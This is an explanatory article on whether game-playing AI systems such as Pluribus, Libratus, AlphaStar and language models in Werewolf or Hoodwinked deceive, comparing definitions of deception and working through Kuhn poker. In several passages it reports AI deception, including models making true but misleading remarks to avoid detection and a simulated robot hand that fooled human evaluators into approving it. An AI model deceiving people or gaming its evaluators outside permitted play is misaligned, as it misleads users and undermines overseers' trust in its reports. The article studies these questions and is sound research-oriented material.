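# Bluffing, feints and lies by game-playing AI, and what they show about the ability to deceive

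## What bluffs, feints and lies are, and what is in dispute

Bluffs, feints and lies are moves that win games by misleading an opponent about the position, and computer programs now make all three. In a well-known poker hand from 2019, Pluribus, a program that Carnegie Mellon University built with Facebook, made a large bet against five professionals without holding the best cards. A bet that size usually goes with a strong hand, and the other players folded. Carnegie Mellon University called the play a "massive bluff" in *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

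Few people would deny that a human who made that bet was bluffing, but it is less clear what to conclude about the program. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues (2023) that appeared in a journal in 2024, lists the hand among cases in which AI systems have learned to deceive. A poker player may well find the hand unremarkable, because the rules allow bluffing, everyone at the table expects it, and opponents of a program that bet only on its good hands would soon learn what its bets meant.

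Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports on a review of 18 papers about deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. Where definitions are given, they differ, so the same bet can count as deception under one but not under another.

### Four kinds of game, two kinds of player

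In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Poker and the other games in which programs have bluffed, feinted or lied are hidden-information games, meaning that players cannot see everything that matters.

In poker, players hide their cards from each other. They bet into a common pot and drop out, or "fold", when staying in looks too expensive. The best hand among the remaining players wins the pot, so a player with a poor hand usually needs the others to fold. StarCraft II is a video game of war in which each player builds bases and an army and sees only part of the map. Diplomacy is a board game about the conquest of Europe in which players can see every piece but not each other's plans. They make alliances in private conversation, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. They then write down their moves and reveal them all at once.

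The remaining kind is the social-deduction game, in which some players hide their role and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. In Werewolf, a few secret werewolves kill the villagers one at a time. After each killing, the survivors argue over who the werewolves are and vote to execute a suspect. Among Us is a similar game set on a spaceship, with impostors among the crew.

The AI players differ from one another more than the games do. Pluribus plays poker and can do nothing else. Single-game programs like it usually learn through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Pluribus computed its basic strategy by playing six copies of itself. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, bluffing emerges automatically from the mathematics of poker algorithms, so nobody has to teach such a program to bluff.

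A general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, comes to the table by another road. It has learned from a huge body of text to handle almost any written task. An experimenter tells it the rules of Werewolf, assigns it a secret role and lets it talk. Whatever it can do in the way of lying, it mostly brought along from human writing. (CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, sits somewhere in between, because it played only one game but negotiated in ordinary English.)

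This difference affects what one may infer from a successful deception. A poker program's bluffing cannot carry over to other tasks, because the program only bets. A language model that plays a werewolf in a game may also be used to answer customers' questions. But Pluribus's developers built it to win, whereas a language model's aim in a game comes from a few lines of instructions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against the common mistake of assuming that the objective of a character in a prompt is also an objective of the model that generates the character's lines.

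### Bluff, feint, lie and misleading truth

A bluff is an action, such as a bet, that misrepresents a hidden position. Outside poker, the word is used more loosely. The linguist Laurence Horn, in *Practice to deceive*, finds no agreement among philosophers, lawyers and business ethicists on what bluffing is, and Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes it in passing as lying about one's cards. Limiting bluffs to actions is useful because it separates betting from talking, an important distinction, and includes the opposite trick, where a player with excellent cards bets timidly to keep the others in the pot.

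A researcher can find bluffs in a record of play without knowing what went on inside the player. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) did this in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* with two algorithms, DQN, which learns from rewards, and CFR, which comes from game theory. They had the two play each other at a simplified form of poker, logged the actions, and found that both bluffed.

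A feint is a visible move toward one target, made to draw the opponent's defence away from another. The soldiers really are marching, but their movement gives a false impression of where the attack will fall. Unlike a bluff, a feint is defined by its purpose, so anyone who calls a program's troop movement a feint is making a claim about why the program moved its troops.

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Lies need language, or at least signs with an agreed meaning, such as a nod in answer to a question.

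A speaker can also mislead by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives an example. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. In a related tactic, the double bluff, someone tells the truth and expects the hearer to take it for a lie, as a werewolf might by announcing "I'm the werewolf".

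### What counts as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in others as a means to some end other than truth. The behaviour must be a regular pattern rather than a single accident, must tend to produce false beliefs in others, and must exist because the system is optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning. This definition is functional, so it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They defend it on practical grounds, arguing that people left with false beliefs suffer the consequences however the philosophical questions about minds are settled. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception functionally but adds the condition that the receiver of a signal must form an incorrect belief and then act on it in a way that benefits the AI system.

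The drawback of such a definition is that it is very broad. Park and colleagues apply it to bluffing, to chatbots that flatter their users, and to language models that repeat popular misconceptions because people often write them down. They concede that these last cases are harder, since the system may in no sense "know" that what it produces is false.

Shkolnikov points to a different weakness in the functional definition with a thought experiment. A device flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit the trade to the user. A quarter of the time, it will trade and conceal. This looks like deceit, although nothing selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. A defender of the definition can answer that the pattern is not systematic, because over many flips the reports match the deeds half the time. But if someone loads the coins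 so that the device usually trades and conceals, the pattern is regular and the device is still not deceiving anyone. The third part of the definition excludes this case, because loaded coins are not optimizing for anything. Applying that part, however, requires knowing something about how the behaviour came about, as well as counting false beliefs.

The main alternative makes intention part of the definition. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a version for AI in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Starace and colleagues restate its conditions. One agent deceives another when it intentionally causes the other to have a belief, the belief is false, and the deceiver does not itself believe it. Starace and colleagues call these conditions functional, which is confusing because the conditions explicitly mention intention and belief. The definition descends from the traditional one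 in philosophy, which Mahon's entry gives as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

A system deceives intentionally when it causes a false belief on purpose and represents that belief as false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming in AI, uses a similar standard, under which the deceiver must mislead another while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are.

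Whether a program can meet such a standard depends partly on what a belief is, and Park and colleagues set out the options in an appendix. Under a dispositional theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a poker program that plays its weak hands in ways that suit weak hands may come close to "believing" that its hand is weak. Representational theories are stricter. They require inner states that carry meaning and help cause behavior, so watching the program play is not enough to show whether it has beliefs.

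There are at least some working tests for language models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, first establishes what a model believes by asking it a neutral question three times, then two questions about related details. The model counts as holding the belief only if its answers agree. Otherwise, a false statement does not count as a lie, because a model that believes nothing about a matter cannot contradict its own belief.

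Lying has a longer list of conditions than deception, and in one respect a shorter one. According to the traditional definition in Mahon's entry, a lie requires that

- someone makes a statement;
- the speaker believes the statement to be false;
- the speaker addresses it to another person;
- the speaker intends that person to believe it is true.

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas deceiving someone requires that the person ends up with a false belief. The statement doesn't have to be false either, as long as the speaker believes it is. In a short story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there.

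The philosopher Thomas Carson rejects the fourth condition, the intention to deceive. His counterexample is a frightened witness who swears falsely that he did not see a murder. The witness does not care whether the jury believes him; he only wants the defendant's friends to leave him alone. Carson thinks this is plainly a lie, and concludes that lying does not require an intention to deceive. His own definition relies instead on warranting a statement, which means promising or guaranteeing, openly or implicitly, that it is true. A person lies if she makes a false statement that she believes to be false or probably false (or at least does not believe to be true), in a context where she thereby warrants its truth, unless she believes she is not warranting it. In a second version, the speaker need only intend to warrant the statement.

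Carson's condition matters for games because of what he concludes from it about bargaining. If two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits, and each knows that the other does, then one who falsely says "That is the highest I can go" has not lied, because he has not guaranteed that his statement is true. The psychologist Paul Ekman similarly argues that a bluff in poker is not a lie, because players are notified through the rules that deception will occur. As early as the seventeenth century, the jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths.

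Carson faulted a rival definition of lying for implying that a notoriously dishonest man cannot lie to people who distrust him. Mahon objects that Carson's own definition seems to imply the same thing.

### Four cases

Four small examples show how far apart these definitions are.

1. A silent bluff: a player bets heavily on a weak hand and says nothing.
2. A werewolf tells the other players, "I am a villager."
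3. A killer makes a true but misleading remark. In Hoodwinked, a text game of murder and accusation, language models playing the killer would say things like "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." Billy has indeed died.
4. A lure by a program with no model of its opponent: the program sends a few units to the edge of the map because in training such moves tended to come before wins. Nothing inside it stands for what the other player thinks.

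| Case | Functional deception | Intentional deception | Lie (traditional) | Lie (Carson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent bluff | Yes, if regular and if opponents misjudge the hand | Only if the player represents the hand as weak and bets in order to hide it | No | No |
| "I am a villager" | Yes, if such claims regularly fool people | Yes, if the speaker represents its role, aims at the false belief and succeeds | Yes, if the speaker has the belief and the aim | Doubtful |
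| True but misleading remark | Yes, if regular and if it fools people | Yes, if the speaker aims at the false belief and succeeds | No | No |
| Lure without a model of the opponent | Yes, if regular and if it fools people | No | No | No |

The silent bluff is not a lie under either definition of lying, because a bet is not a statement. Whether it is deception is less clear. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus calculated how it would act with every hand it could possibly hold and balanced its strategy across all of them, so that opponents could not read its cards from its bets. Suppose a professional who knows this correctly estimates that some share of these bets are bluffs, and folds because calling would cost too much. She has lost the pot, but it is hard to name a false belief that she holds, since she was rightly uncertain about the program's cards. The functional definition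 requires a false belief, and a fold alone does not show that there was one. In practice people do misjudge hands, so it will often be correct to call a bluff deception under this definition, but showing this requires evidence about the player who folded as well as about the program.

The two accounts of lying differ on the werewolf. Under the traditional definition, a werewolf who says "I am a villager" is lying. Under Carson's, the speaker may not be guaranteeing anything, because everybody sat down knowing that some players would say exactly this sentence falsely. In that respect the players resemble the two negotiators. But each negotiator knows that the other is misstating his limit, whereas most of the people who claim to be villagers in Werewolf are villagers, and the discussion would be pointless if nobody gave such claims any weight. Carson himself writes that warranting a statement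 presupposes using it to invite or influence belief, and the werewolf is certainly doing that. Mahon, reviewing Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that the notion of warranting becomes unclear at this point. On balance, Carson's definition probably doesn't count the werewolf's claim as a lie, since a player who thinks "it's only a game" does not take herself to be vouching for what she says. The traditional definition is closer to how people talk about these games. Under it, the claim is both a lie and permitted deception, meaning deception that the rules of a game allow and that all players expect.

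When a language model plays the werewolf, the prompt gives it the role and the aim of going undetected. Its falsehoods can still count as deceit under Shkolnikov's definition, which allows the objective to come from outside the system. He objects only to the further claim that the model came up with the deceptive aim by itself.

A lie detector would miss the remark about poor Billy, because no sentence in it is false and so it is not a lie under either definition. Park and colleagues grant that nobody could identify it as deceptive from the words alone. They classify it as deception because such statements measurably reduced the chance that players who had not witnessed the murder would identify the killer. An experiment that only counts false statements will therefore understate how much a model misleads.

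The lure separates functional from intentional deception most clearly, and real programs come close to it without quite matching it. Tuomas Sandholm and Brown, who built Pluribus and an earlier poker program that beat top professionals, explained that the earlier one kept no statistics on its opponent and never looked at the opponent's cards, even after they had been shown. It had no model of its particular opponent, though its strategy still accounted for what an opponent in general might do. A purer example from outside games is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained on human approval. It learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made reviewers think it had grasped the ball. Park and colleagues note that the system was not explicitly aware of the human evaluator.

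Shkolnikov tests whether a lure is aimed at the opponent's beliefs by looking for a preference that changes with the expected advantage of misleading the opponent. In StarCraft, this would mean letting the opponent see the whole map. A player who feints in order to deceive should then stop, because the trick no longer works. If a program keeps sending a small group of units to the edge of the map, it was following a habit that happened to fool people.

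### Ability, inclination and the two arguments

A definition of deception does not settle whether a person or system has the capability to deceive, the propensity to deceive, or both. Capability is what they can do when they try or are asked to, and propensity is what they tend to do when they have a choice. An actor who plays a swindler so well that the audience would hand over its savings has the capability, but nobody infers from this that she cheats her friends. Her neighbour, who tells small, clumsy lies every day and rarely gets away with one, has a strong propensity to deceive but little capability.

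Shkolnikov makes a similar distinction for AI between deceptive capability and deceptive selection. If a swindler uses a language model to write fraudulent letters, the deceptive objective belongs to the swindler, unless the model selects misleading text for its expected effect.

An experiment that measures the ability to deceive can easily be mistaken for one that measures the inclination to deceive. In a test by the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, which Park and colleagues describe, a burglar asks the model which room holds the expensive item, and the prompt states that the model wants to prevent the theft. GPT-4 pointed to the room with the cheap item 98.33% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out which answer would mislead the burglar, but weak evidence that it is inclined to mislead people, because the prompt supplied the goal and most honest people would also mislead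 a burglar. The same problem arises in games. A language model playing a werewolf is instructed to stay hidden, so its lies are mainly evidence of ability. Some games leave more room for choice. A Diplomacy player can keep every promise, at some disadvantage, so one that breaks its promises has passed over an honest option that the rules allowed.

Two arguments about what this play shows often don't answer each other, because one is about capability and the other is about propensity. The first is that systems that bluff, feint and lie well enough to beat people have learned to deceive, and that the ability is real even though they learned or showed it in a game. The second is that deception allowed by a game's rules is no evidence of how a system will behave where deception is not allowed.

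## Bluffing in poker

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace the mathematical study of poker back to Émile Borel and John von Neumann. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, and Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, showed that bluffing follows from the rules in simplified versions of the game. Kuhn also disagrees with the common opinion that the psychology of bluffing puts poker beyond the reach of mathematics. If bluffing does follow from the rules, a program may come to bluff simply by getting better at poker, and one has to be careful about inferring cunning from its bluffs.

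### Why good players bluff

*The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2009) quotes two motives for bluffing from von Neumann and Morgenstern. One is to look strong while holding weak cards, so that opponents fold. The other is to look weak while holding strong cards, so that they stay in and pay. Even a failed bluff can serve the second motive, because opponents who have caught a player betting on a weak hand will be readier to pay to see her cards next time, when she may have the best hand.

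A player who never bluffs reveals the strength of her hand when she bets. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question session about their poker program Libratus, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that keeping the program from giving off "tells" mattered far more than reading its opponents' tells. They gave never bluffing as an example of a tell.

How often to bluff is harder to work out. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Noam Brown explained why by comparing poker with chess. A good chess opening is good however often a player uses it. In poker, a bluff by someone known for never bluffing will probably work, but opponents soon start calling someone who bluffs all the time. So a poker player needs to find the right probability for each action as well as the right actions.

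### Kuhn poker

Kuhn simplified poker until he could solve it completely. His deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, here Ruth and Sam, each put one chip in the pot and draw a card, and nobody sees the third card. Ruth goes first. She can bet one more chip or "check", which means passing without a bet. If she bets, Sam either calls by matching her bet, or folds and loses the chip he has already put in. If she checks, Sam can check too or bet, and if he bets, Ruth calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

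A player with the king should never fold, and a player with the jack should never call. Ruth gains nothing by betting a queen, because Sam will fold a jack and call with a king. The less obvious decisions are whether Ruth should ever bet a jack and whether Sam should call her bet with a queen.

Suppose that Ruth bets every king and never a jack. Sam will notice that she bets only with a king, and he will fold his queens. Ruth would then do better to bluff with her jacks. If she checks a jack, she is sure to lose her one chip. If she bets it, she wins a chip when Sam has the queen and loses two when he has the king, an average loss of half a chip.

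If Ruth bets every jack, half of the bets Sam faces when he holds a queen are bluffs. Calling then breaks even on average, while folding loses him a chip, so he should always call. But if he always calls, Ruth loses two chips on each bluff instead of the one she would lose by checking, so she should stop bluffing.

The way out is to bluff some of the time. In one solution of the game, Ruth always bets her king and bets her jack one time in three. When Sam holds the queen, Ruth is equally likely to have either of the other cards, so of every four bets he faces, three come from kings and one from a jack. He should put the probability of a bluff at 1/4. If he calls, he wins two chips when she is bluffing and loses two when she isn't:

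1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1

Folding also costs him one chip, so he gains nothing by calling more often or less often. Sam, for his part, calls with the queen one time in three. Ruth's bluff then loses two chips against a king and breaks even against a queen (1/3 × −2 + 2/3 × 1 = 0). On average it loses one chip, exactly as much as checking does. The full solution looks like this:

| Card | Ruth (acts first) | Sam (acts second) |
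|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets one time in three; otherwise checks, and folds if Sam bets | Folds to a bet; after a check, bets one time in three |
| Queen | Checks; calls two times in three if Sam bets | Calls a bet one time in three; after a check, checks |
| King | Bets | Calls a bet; after a check, bets |

Ruth and Sam are now playing mixed strategies, which are rules that choose among actions with fixed probabilities. Together their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. For two players, the definition in Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, comes to this:

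u₁(σ₁\*, σ₂\*) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂\*) for every strategy σ₁

Here u₁ stands for Ruth's expected winnings, the starred strategies are the ones in the table, and σ₁ is any other strategy she might try. The same has to hold for Sam.

Betting the jack earns Ruth no more than giving it up, but bluffing makes her opponent more likely to call when she has a good hand. Sam's bluffs are the easiest example. With the strategies in the table, he wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If he stops bluffing with his jack and changes nothing else, Ruth can fold her queen whenever he bets, because he bets only kings. She used to call two times in three, and each call against a king lost her an extra chip. Her queen meets his king in one deal out of six, so folding saves her 2/3 × 1/6, or 1/9 of a chip per hand, and Sam goes from winning 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18.

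Kuhn poker has other equilibria. Ruth can bluff less, as long as she bets her king three times as often as her jack, and at the extreme she never bets. But in every equilibrium, Sam bluffs with his jack one time in three after Ruth checks.

Bluffing does not always require choosing at random. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's model, in which the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with the ones in between. The bets with low hands are bluffs, and the player makes them without randomizing. Norman shows, however, that this equilibrium disappears once the player can choose among many bet sizes. In his replacement solution, the player uses mixed strategies to bluff with low hands.

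### How a program comes to bluff

Real poker is far too big to solve in this way. The two-player game that Libratus played has about 10¹⁶¹ situations that a player can face. Programs therefore approach an equilibrium by trial and error, usually with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). For each action in each situation, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better or worse that action would have done than the strategy it was using. It then shifts its play toward the actions with high totals.

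Ruth's jack shows how this produces a bluff. In the first round of training, both players choose each option with equal probability. Betting the jack loses only half a chip on average, because Sam folds half the time, even with a king. Checking loses 1.25 chips on average, because Ruth sometimes mistakenly calls when Sam bets afterwards. Since she bets and checks equally often, her average loss is 0.875. The regret for betting is therefore −0.5 − (−0.875) = +0.375, and the regret for checking is −0.375. In the standard version of CFR, a player uses only actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals, so Ruth bets every jack in round two.

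Sam now calls with both the queen and the king, because calling did better than folding with each card in round one. Ruth's bluff therefore loses two chips, whereas checking would have lost one. Her total for checking rises by 1, to 0.625, while her total for betting stays at 0.375. In round three she bets her jack 37.5% of the time, which happens to be close to the one in three of the worked solution. The strategies keep swinging after that, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

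Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper on Pluribus, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describes a version of CFR that samples hands instead of working through the whole game each time. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. The program picks one player whose strategy it will update, deals a simulated hand and plays it out, using the current strategy of every player.
2. It goes back over each decision that player made and works out how the other available actions would have turned out, including the further decisions they would have led to.
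3. For each action, it adds the difference between what that action would have earned and what the player's strategy did earn to the action's regret.
4. It changes the player's strategy so that actions with higher regret become more likely.

The program can answer these "what if" questions because it plays every seat itself, so it can calculate how the other players would have responded. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, CFR provably leads to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players.

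The program starts with the rules and the payoffs, and the steps above include no instruction to bluff. It bets weak hands because in some situations betting them did better than the alternatives. It also doesn't need to guess what an opponent is thinking, since it computes the opponents' strategies by the same procedure as its own.

Much simpler learners bluff too. Guazzini and Vilone simulated four players who began by folding, calling and raising with equal probability. After each hand, a player made its last action more likely if it had won chips and less likely if it had lost them. The researchers report that bluffing emerged, and that the best bluffer usually won. But their evidence in the four-player simulation is rather indirect. With middling hands, the players' willingness to raise did not fall steadily as the pot grew, and Guazzini and Vilone interpreted these irregularities as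 bluffs.

The comparison of CFR and DQN by Začiragić and colleagues is more direct. DQN uses a neural network to estimate how much each action will earn and, except when exploring at random, takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't reason about equilibria. The two algorithms played Leduc hold'em, in which each player has one private card and one shared card appears halfway through. The game usually uses a six-card deck, but this experiment used 52 cards. The algorithms trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 for evaluation.

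The researchers counted a raise as an attempted bluff if the player had no pair and a card below a ten, and as a successful one if the opponent folded at once. CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN, but their success rates were similar, at 36% for CFR and 34% for DQN. A stricter test, based on which hands each algorithm usually raised with, gave 37% for CFR and 39% for DQN. They conclude that bluffing comes from the game rather than from a particular algorithm. This seems right, but the evidence is limited because neither player was fully trained. CFR's training was too short to reach an equilibrium, and the simpler test also counts mistaken raises as bluffs.

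### Libratus and Pluribus

In 2017, Libratus played four of the world's best professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet everything at any time. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, with $200,000 in prizes for the humans. According to Sandholm and Brown, the program won by $1.8 million in chips, or $15 a hand, with a standard opening bet (the "big blind") of $100. They put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002.

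An earlier program had lost to professionals in 2015. Brown said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the program had acted almost instantly, while the humans sometimes thought for minutes about a hard decision. His team then enabled Libratus to work out a better strategy during the hand, which improved its play far more than further training in advance had.

Brown's team also let Libratus bet ten times the size of the pot, a last-minute addition that they didn't expect it to use. It used it often. Human players normally bet no more than about the size of the pot, and in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes over whether the program was bluffing. Professionals have since taken up these "overbets" themselves. (Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as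 a neural-network program, but Brown and Sandholm list it among the programs that computed their strategies with CFR.)

Two years later, Pluribus played five opponents at once. Programs had already beaten top humans at two-player ("heads-up") poker, both with and without limits on the bets, and the advance that Brown and Sandholm claim for Pluribus is in the six-player game. Park and colleagues, in the 2023 preprint of their survey, mistakenly call Pluribus the first program to reach superhuman level in heads-up poker.

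The difference matters because an equilibrium strategy guarantees less with six players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With more players, even a perfectly computed equilibrium strategy may lose. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and if each seller follows a different one, they may end up side by side. So nobody can prove that Pluribus bluffs at the right frequencies, and researchers can only judge its play by whether it wins.

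Pluribus learned without any record of human play. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on one server, using 12,400 core hours. Renting that much computing would have cost about $144 at the time. In self-play it tried "limping", or entering the pot by just matching the big blind, but gradually stopped, which matches human experts' advice for most positions. It used "donk betting", which experts also advise against, far more than professionals do.

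After the first round of betting, Pluribus refines this strategy for the current situation. It allows for each player continuing with the basic strategy or with a version of it that folds more, calls more or raises more. This discourages unbalanced play, because an opponent could switch to whichever version exploits it. The calculation uses the cards and the bets but not the players' habits, so Pluribus will not bluff a nervous player more than a stubborn one.

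Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats, against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

| | Five humans, one Pluribus | One human, five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, of whom five played each day | 2, playing separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 for each professional |
| Incentive | $50,000, shared according to results | $2,000 each, and $2,000 more for the better result |
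| Pluribus's winnings, in big blinds per 100 hands | 4.8 (standard error 2.5) | 3.2 (standard error 1.5) |
| p-value (one-tailed) | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The winnings are statistically adjusted for luck. Brown and Sandholm call 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands a very high rate for six-player poker, but the uncertainty around it is large. They tested only whether Pluribus was profitable; a test that also allowed for the possibility that it was losing would have given a p-value of about 0.056 for the main format, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the other format, Pluribus beat Darren Elias by 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands and Chris Ferguson (who, with Thomas Ferguson, wrote the paper on von Neumann's poker models) by 2.5, though the result against Ferguson alone could well have been luck. Still, Pluribus won in both formats. Each player in the main format kept the same alias, so the humans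 could track their opponents' habits, and Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days suggest that they found no weakness to exploit.

### Language models at the table

Pluribus bluffs well but cannot discuss bluffing. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) found that language models, by contrast, can often discuss bluffing and the odds sensibly but still choose actions at the wrong frequencies.

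The researchers tested eight model configurations, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They described a hand of two-player poker, asked for the probability of each action, and compared the answers with those of a solver, a program that computes a close approximation to equilibrium. The models' probabilities differed from the solver's by an average of 0.211 per action. Their most likely action matched the solver's only 57.2% of the time.

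In one example, a player holds a ten and a nine and faces a raise after the shared cards eight, six and five. The model correctly identified that only a seven would complete the straight, but it mostly favored folding. The solver never folds this hand; it sometimes calls and sometimes raises. Part of the reason is that a player who always folded such hands would never have the best hand when a seven appeared, and opponents could exploit this.

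Wang and colleagues blame the models' training text. People write about memorable hands and argue over the single best move, but an equilibrium is a plan for every hand a player might hold, and nobody writes about most of those hands. Under such a plan, a player may bet a weak hand so that opponents can't assume every bet means a strong one, and may check a better hand because it can win without a bet. In a pilot experiment, further training on poker forum posts taught an open model the vocabulary and some rules of thumb but did not reliably teach it to reason about a whole range of hands.

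Adding numerical summaries from the solver raised the average error to 0.256. Adding instead a short rule that explained why the solver treats two similar hands differently lowered the error to 0.100 and raised agreement on the most likely action to 76.1%. This shows that the models can use the logic of mixing when it is explained for a similar hand, though the explanation doesn't enable them to play poker independently.

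Their play against an opponent shows the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark from GTO Wizard, a poker-software company that employs one of them, in which the best model tested, GPT-5.3, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands to an approximate equilibrium strategy. The professionals lost about 15 per 100 hands to Libratus, although the opponent and conditions were different. Newer models may well do better, but a model's fluent explanation of why it bluffed is poor evidence that it can bluff at the right rate.

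### Is anyone deceived?

Most people would say a bluff is obviously deception. *The Moral Poker Face*, an essay on the ethics of bluffing, calls it essentially nothing more than a type of deception. Kuhn poker makes it possible to check this claim against what the opponent believes.

Suppose Sam knows Ruth's strategy. When he holds the queen and she bets, he correctly puts the probability of a bluff at 1/4. Ruth could publish her strategy without reducing her expected winnings. Brown claims the same for equilibrium play in full-sized two-player poker, where someone who worked out his exact strategy over 10,000 hands still couldn't beat it on average. Most swindles, by contrast, stop working when the victim learns how they are done. Sam knows how Ruth bluffs and believes nothing false, so on the functional definition she has not deceived him.

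*Maybe lying can't exist*, an online essay, raises a similar puzzle about a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, and mates and predators send the signal equally often, it gives no information about which one is there, so it doesn't push the prey toward a false belief. The essay reports that some authors, including Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, are willing to accept that such a signal is not deceptive, even though it seems to be. Ruth's bet, by contrast, does carry information. She bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so Sam is right to treat a bet as evidence of a king, and this leads him away from the truth when she has the jack.

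The economist Joel Sobel argues in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) that deception is compatible with equilibrium. He counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have. Sobel is writing about messages, but the same test can be applied to bets, and by that test Ruth's bluff deceives Sam. Before she acts, Sam gives her an even chance of having the jack. When she bets it, his estimate falls to 1/4. If she had checked, he would have known that she had the jack, because in this equilibrium she never checks a king.

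The same bluff doesn't deceive Sam when he has the king. Ruth never bets a queen, so he can tell she has the jack, and he calls.

Both answers are defensible. Sam's estimate is correct given what he has seen, and Ruth has chosen to show him misleading evidence. Still, if everyone at the table knew the equilibrium, the bluffing would hardly count as deception in the functional sense.

No real player is in Sam's position, because nobody knows the correct odds for 10¹⁶¹ situations. Each evening, Libratus's opponents received a log of every hand the program had held that day, including those it had never had to show, and they still lost. Players with such incomplete knowledge have to judge particular hands, and they sometimes judge wrongly. A professional who decides that Libratus must have the best hand, and folds to a bluff, has acted on a false belief that the program's bet produced.

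It is unclear how often this happened. Professionals spent five minutes over some of Libratus's bets, which suggests doubt more than false belief, and good strategy aims to create doubt. Brown says that playing well tends to put the opponent in situations with no obvious decision, like Sam's with his queen. Winnings can't show how often players were misled, but an experimenter could find out by asking players, before they call or fold, how likely they think a bluff is, and comparing their answers with how often the program was bluffing in those situations.

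## Feints in StarCraft and Stratego

In StarCraft II, the "fog of war" hides most of the map, so a defender has to guess where the next attack will come. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues list DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar among the systems that have learned to deceive. They write that it sends troops to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. Game theory makes this plausible, because feints are useful in games with hidden information. But the evidence that AlphaStar feints is much weaker than the evidence that Pluribus bluffs.

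### Why feints pay

Suppose an attacker can strike either a main base or an outpost, and the defender can guard only one. The table shows the attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards the main base | Defender guards the outpost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the main base | 0 | 3 |
| Attack the outpost | 2 | 0 |

As in poker, the equilibrium of this game is a mixed strategy. The attacker strikes the main base two times in five, and the defender guards it three times in five. Either attack then gains 1.2 points on average (2/5 × 3 = 3/5 × 2). *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) uses a game of the same form, with different numbers, to discuss the 1944 D-Day landings.

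If the attacker first sends a few troops toward one of the targets, in full view and without losing anything by it, this achieves nothing between perfectly rational players. If the movement gave the defender any useful information, he would use it to lose less, and the attacker would do better to make her movements uninformative. So in equilibrium the defender ignores them. Yet *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) points out that deception often succeeds in such games in real life. Before landing in Normandy, the Allies built a sham army of plywood aeroplanes and inflatable tanks in south-east England to suggest an attack at Calais. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) reports that nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais even after the landings had begun.

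Hendricks and McAfee explain this by assuming that feints use up resources and that the defender sees them imperfectly. In their model, the attacker divides a fixed force between two targets. The defender receives a possibly wrong report of which target is getting more, then divides his own force.

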